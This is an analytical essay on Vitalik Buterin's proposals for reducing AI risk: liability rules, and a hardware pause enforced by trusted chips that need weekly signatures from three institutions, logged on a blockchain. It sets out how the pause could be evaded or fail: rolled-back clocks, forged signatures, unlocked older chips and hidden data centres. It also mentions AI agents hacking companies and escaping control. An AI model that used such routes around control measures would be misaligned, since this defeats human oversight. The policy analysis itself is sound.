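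For public information, Buterin praises Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts. A note appears only if people who have usually disagreed both rate it helpful, so one political faction can't easily push its own notes through. Researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford estimated in 2025 that reposts fell by about 46% after a note appeared. Over a post's whole life the reduction was only about 12%, because much of the sharing happened before the note appeared. Users' ratings decide which notes appear, but X can switch the system off, so it is only partly decentralised.

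Each of these defences works at least partly against human attackers or natural diseases. None of the evidence covers an AI far more capable than people, which might find weaknesses that no proof or filter addresses.

Defences are also difficult to fund, because people benefit whether or not they contribute, as they do with cleaner air. Buterin has promoted quadratic funding, in which many small donations attract more money from a shared fund than one large donation of the same total. Each project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the project is entitled to $10,000, while a single $100 donation attracts nothing extra. Buterin accepts the criticism that this can become a popularity contest, which is a problem for defences that people don't see working.

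### Liability

Some people in AI safety replied to Buterin's 2023 essay that the world might not have time to build the defences he proposed. They argued that if general AI was three years away and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) another three, someone would also have to slow down the dangerous technology. In 2025 Buterin responded by describing two measures he would support if the risk was very high and only about five years remained.

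Buterin was wary of ordinary regulation because he thought it tended to fit current technology too closely. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but DeepSeek soon reported training a leading model for about $6 million. He also considered armed forces the most likely source of a superintelligence catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own from safety rules.

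The first measure was legal liability for harm, which needs no such threshold. Buterin would start by holding users liable, since they decide what an AI does. Users who might have to pay for damage have a reason to prefer a tool that regularly checks what they want over an agent that acts alone for weeks. This fits his objection to Automaton.

Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, though. Someone with $1 million who causes $10 billion of damage can cover only a ten-thousandth of it, and would lose no more if the damage were ten times worse. Buterin thinks this objection may be exaggerated but accepts that someone with money must have a reason to take care. He is therefore open to holding AI service providers, and perhaps developers, liable. Liability for service providers does not cover people who run open models themselves, but he thought this manageable because the strongest models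 would probably be closed. That assumption was reasonable in January 2025 but is weaker now that Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched Mythos 5 in hacking tests.

Buterin also makes the more unusual suggestion of holding people liable if an AI takes over their devices and uses them to cause catastrophic harm. Nobody would need to find the attacker, and owners would have a reason to secure their machines beforehand. In May, for example, a hacker's AI agent found n8n servers that were still vulnerable even though a fix already existed. The rule could be harsh on a small hospital with one IT technician, and Buterin warns against imposing liability everywhere. Compulsory insurance might help, since an insurer could check the hospital's security and would have the money to pay victims.

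### How the shared pause would work

Buterin would turn to a hardware pause only if he became convinced that liability was too weak. The pause is meant to make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment. Epoch AI found that the computation used for frontier models grew fivefold a year. At that rate, a 90% cut would undo about 1.4 years of growth and a 99% cut about 2.9 years.

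He mentions simpler methods, such as registering hardware and verifying where it is, then describes a more advanced one:

1. Manufacturers add a trusted chip to industrial-scale AI hardware, the kind that fills data centres. Consumer devices such as laptops don't get one.
2. Every week, three major international institutions decide whether to sign a permission. At least one of the three must have no military ties.
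3. The trusted chip checks for all three signatures and lets the hardware keep working only if it finds them.
4. The permission does not name any particular device, so the same one works on all of them.
5. If necessary, the chip also demands a cryptographic proof that the signatures have appeared on a blockchain.

The blockchain prevents the institutions from giving permission in secret. Without it, they could secretly send a permission only to one army's data centre, even if that permission would work on every device. If the hardware accepts only a permission that is on a public blockchain, the army can't use it until everyone else can copy it. The blockchain plays no part in deciding whether to pause, and it cannot stop any machine.

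Such a pause would be much slower than OpenAI's Control Room, which takes 35 seconds. If the institutions changed their minds just after signing, the hardware could run for nearly another week. The system therefore suits a danger that builds up over months, and would do little to stop an agent that was already escaping.

Buterin doesn't explain how a chip would determine the current week. If an owner could set its clock back, an old permission might work again. A chip could instead count its own running time and reject any permission it had already used. The scheme would then depend on sealed hardware, which skilled attackers have sometimes broken. A government determined to keep thousands of processors running could probably afford to attempt such an attack.

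### Who would hold the keys

Buterin does not name the three institutions. Because all of them must sign, anyone who wanted to keep the hardware running despite a danger would have to persuade all three. But any one of them could also stop the world's data centres by itself, whether because of a mistake, a cyberattack or pressure from its host country.

Suppose each institution independently has a 0.1% chance of wrongly failing to sign in any given week. The chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year is

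1 − 0.999^(3 × 52) ≈ 14%

If any two signatures were enough, the chance of an accidental pause would fall to about 0.02%, but two institutions would have to agree before a real pause could begin. A compromise would be to require all three signatures but let hardware run for a few days after a missed one. This would prevent many accidental pauses but delay every justified one.

The institutions could easily end an accidental shutdown by publishing a new permission, and the machines would start again. But the shutdown could do a lot of damage in the meantime to hospitals and other services that relied on the hardware.

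Someone might also forge the signatures. On 6 December 2026 Buterin warned that the cryptography behind Ethereum's validator signatures was no longer comfortably safe and that a government might be able to break it. Torpey (2026), in *Ethereum Founder Says Part of the Network's Cryptography Is 'No Longer Comfortably Safe'*, stresses that Buterin was relying on rumours, not a published attack. The pause could use a different signature method, but chips last for years, and a method that looks safe when installed may not stay safe. Manufacturers could make the method replaceable, but whoever controlled the updates would then have their own way to control the pause.

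### Old chips and small models

Chips already in data centres have no such lock. If the world's AI computing capacity tripled every year and all new hardware had the lock, older chips would make up a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. The pause could reach 90% of capacity after about two years and 99% after about four. If capacity only doubled each year, reaching 90% would take more than three years and reaching 99% more than six. Manufacturers would therefore have to start installing the lock long before anyone knew whether a pause was necessary. Governments could order the owners of older machines to turn them off, but they could exempt favoured users from a legal order much more easily than from a hardware lock.

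The pause would also exempt consumer hardware, because Buterin does not want remote shutdown switches in laptops or coercion of small countries that refuse to take part. It would stop most people from using a model as large as Kimi K3, but a model small enough for a gaming computer would keep working. People could still link consumer machines for decentralised training.

Buterin admits both of his measures are stopgaps. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today.

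How much this matters depends on the danger. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that the biggest current threat is AI that keeps improving itself, that this takes an enormous amount of computing, and that governments should therefore stop frontier development instead of banning open weights. Although danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models, the point about computing is reasonable and favours a hardware pause. But a biology model that could help someone start a pandemic wouldn't need to improve itself, so a pause might not affect it.

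### Whether governments would agree

Buterin's main argument to governments is that the pause would bind everyone equally. He contrasts the pause with a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wanted the United States to race to a decisive lead and then make China accept limits. Buterin thinks Aschenbrenner's plan could combine the dangers of an arms race with those of central control.

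Equal limits would set the leading country back more than its rivals, however, because they could spend the pause copying its methods. Armed forces would lose computing power along with everyone else. Buterin counts the difficulty of exempting them as a strength, but military leaders would probably oppose it more than any other feature. A country that makes its own chips could leave the lock out.

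Random inspections could deter some of this cheating. If 1% of a country's declared chips lacked the lock, checking 500 at random would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors can only sample chips they know about, so they would miss a secret data centre.

Political interest in slowing AI had grown by late 2026. According to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI backed a call for leading companies to improve their models more slowly, and the White House pushed back. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. A national pause of that kind would still be much easier to agree on than giving three foreign or international bodies a weekly veto over every large data centre.

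### Whether defences would arrive in time

In July 2025 Buterin responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and leads to either utopia or everyone's death by 2030. He objected that the scenario gave the leading AI vast new powers while everyone else's defences barely improved. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, reposted his argument with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). Buterin has a point, because defenders can use AI too. But they may get the best AI later than an attacker does, and they have to install the defences it designs.

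The events of 2026 gave some support to both views. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recall that by March Anthropic had found that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and that in April it began Project Glasswing to try to head off a cybersecurity crisis. In July, AI agents from OpenAI were breaking into other companies. Defenders therefore got a head start, but only of a few months. They got it because Anthropic kept the model closed and under its central control, which is awkward for d/acc.

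Biological defences take longer to build. Factories can produce portable air filters quickly, but replacing the ventilation in a country's schools and offices would take many years. A pause of one or two years would help most if governments had already paid for designs, factories and trials.

The pause would also limit defenders' use of AI. Buterin expects AI to speed up defensive research, but the system couldn't exempt anyone, including armies and vaccine laboratories. Researchers would have to share the remaining 1% to 10% of computing power with everyone else. A partial remedy would be to find as many software flaws and test as many vaccine designs as possible in the months before a pause, then build the defences during it.

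### The dispute over a race by careful companies

*Contra Scott on SURA* (November 2026) applies Buterin's preference for equal limits to AI companies. Supporters of SURA, or "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", say employees should resign and warn the press and governments if they believe their company is recklessly building something that could end the world. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes this because he wants to preserve a fallback called Plan C. Under Plan C, safety-minded companies would build the largest lead they could, pause together just before AI became extremely dangerous, make one system safe, and release it before less careful rivals caught up.

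Buterin argues that this is much the same as a nationalist race, despite its gentler tone. He borrows Alexander's own earlier distinction between methods that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate, and methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Any company can think of itself as the careful one and race ahead. If several do, each may see the others as a threat, as EconoTimes explains in *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). Pausing all large data centres avoids having to decide which company deserves to win.

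Alexander calls a mutual pause that includes governments his first choice, in a passage quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, strongly disagrees with him but thinks the practical differences are smaller than they appear. If governments refuse to pause, Alexander would want the most careful companies to lead, while Buterin would rather spread both AI and defences widely.

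EconoTimes describes Buterin's alternative as a mix of public access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. He sympathises with Chinese and other open-weight developers because their models reduce the lead of closed companies and give more people defensive tools. This position is more reasonable for hacking than for biology, where defences take much longer to build.

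EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) also lists splitting a model's weights among his suggestions. Splitting the weights seems a better fit for the most dangerous models, because no holder of one part could run the model alone, though the public could not download those models.

### Too much control or too little

Many people who like blockchains will dislike a chip that needs permission to run. They might accept it in data centres but still fear that governments would later extend it to laptops. Buterin replies that the nuisance of getting new signatures every week would discourage this. That is not very reassuring, because most laptops go online every day and could fetch the signatures automatically. A better safeguard is that billions of existing devices don't have such a chip, so extending the scheme would take many years and provoke a lot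 of opposition.

Buterin shares some of this distrust of governments. In March 2026 he said he was no longer closely aligned with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had received about $500 million from his 2021 donation of a joke cryptocurrency. According to Particle News, he worried that its large-scale lobbying could have authoritarian results or lead to a ban on open-source AI, and he preferred to fund secure hardware, cybersecurity and early detection of pandemics. He can fund those without anyone's permission, but the hardware pause could hardly happen without a lot of lobbying.

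Others think his measures are far too weak. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction, and call for an aggressive policy response. On that view, a two-year delay helps only if researchers use it to learn how to control such a system. A list of possible measures in Clark's newsletter goes much further than Buterin, including chips that can run models but not train them, inspectors inside AI companies, and limits on releasing powerful open weights. Such run-only chips would have one clear advantage over Buterin's, because hospitals could keep using existing AI during a pause on training.

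Another objection is economic. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI's rapid progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, so a pause would probably end in a long slump. Under Buterin's proposal, data centres could restart as soon as the institutions signed again, but investment in new ones might take longer to return. People who want a longer delay may see this as an advantage.

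The signature system would not by itself end the pause after two years, because the institutions could keep withholding their signatures. People who think two years is too short would welcome this, but it would alarm anyone who fears a permanent central authority. Governments could set a date after which the hardware would run without permission, but anyone planning to build a dangerous system could then wait for that date.
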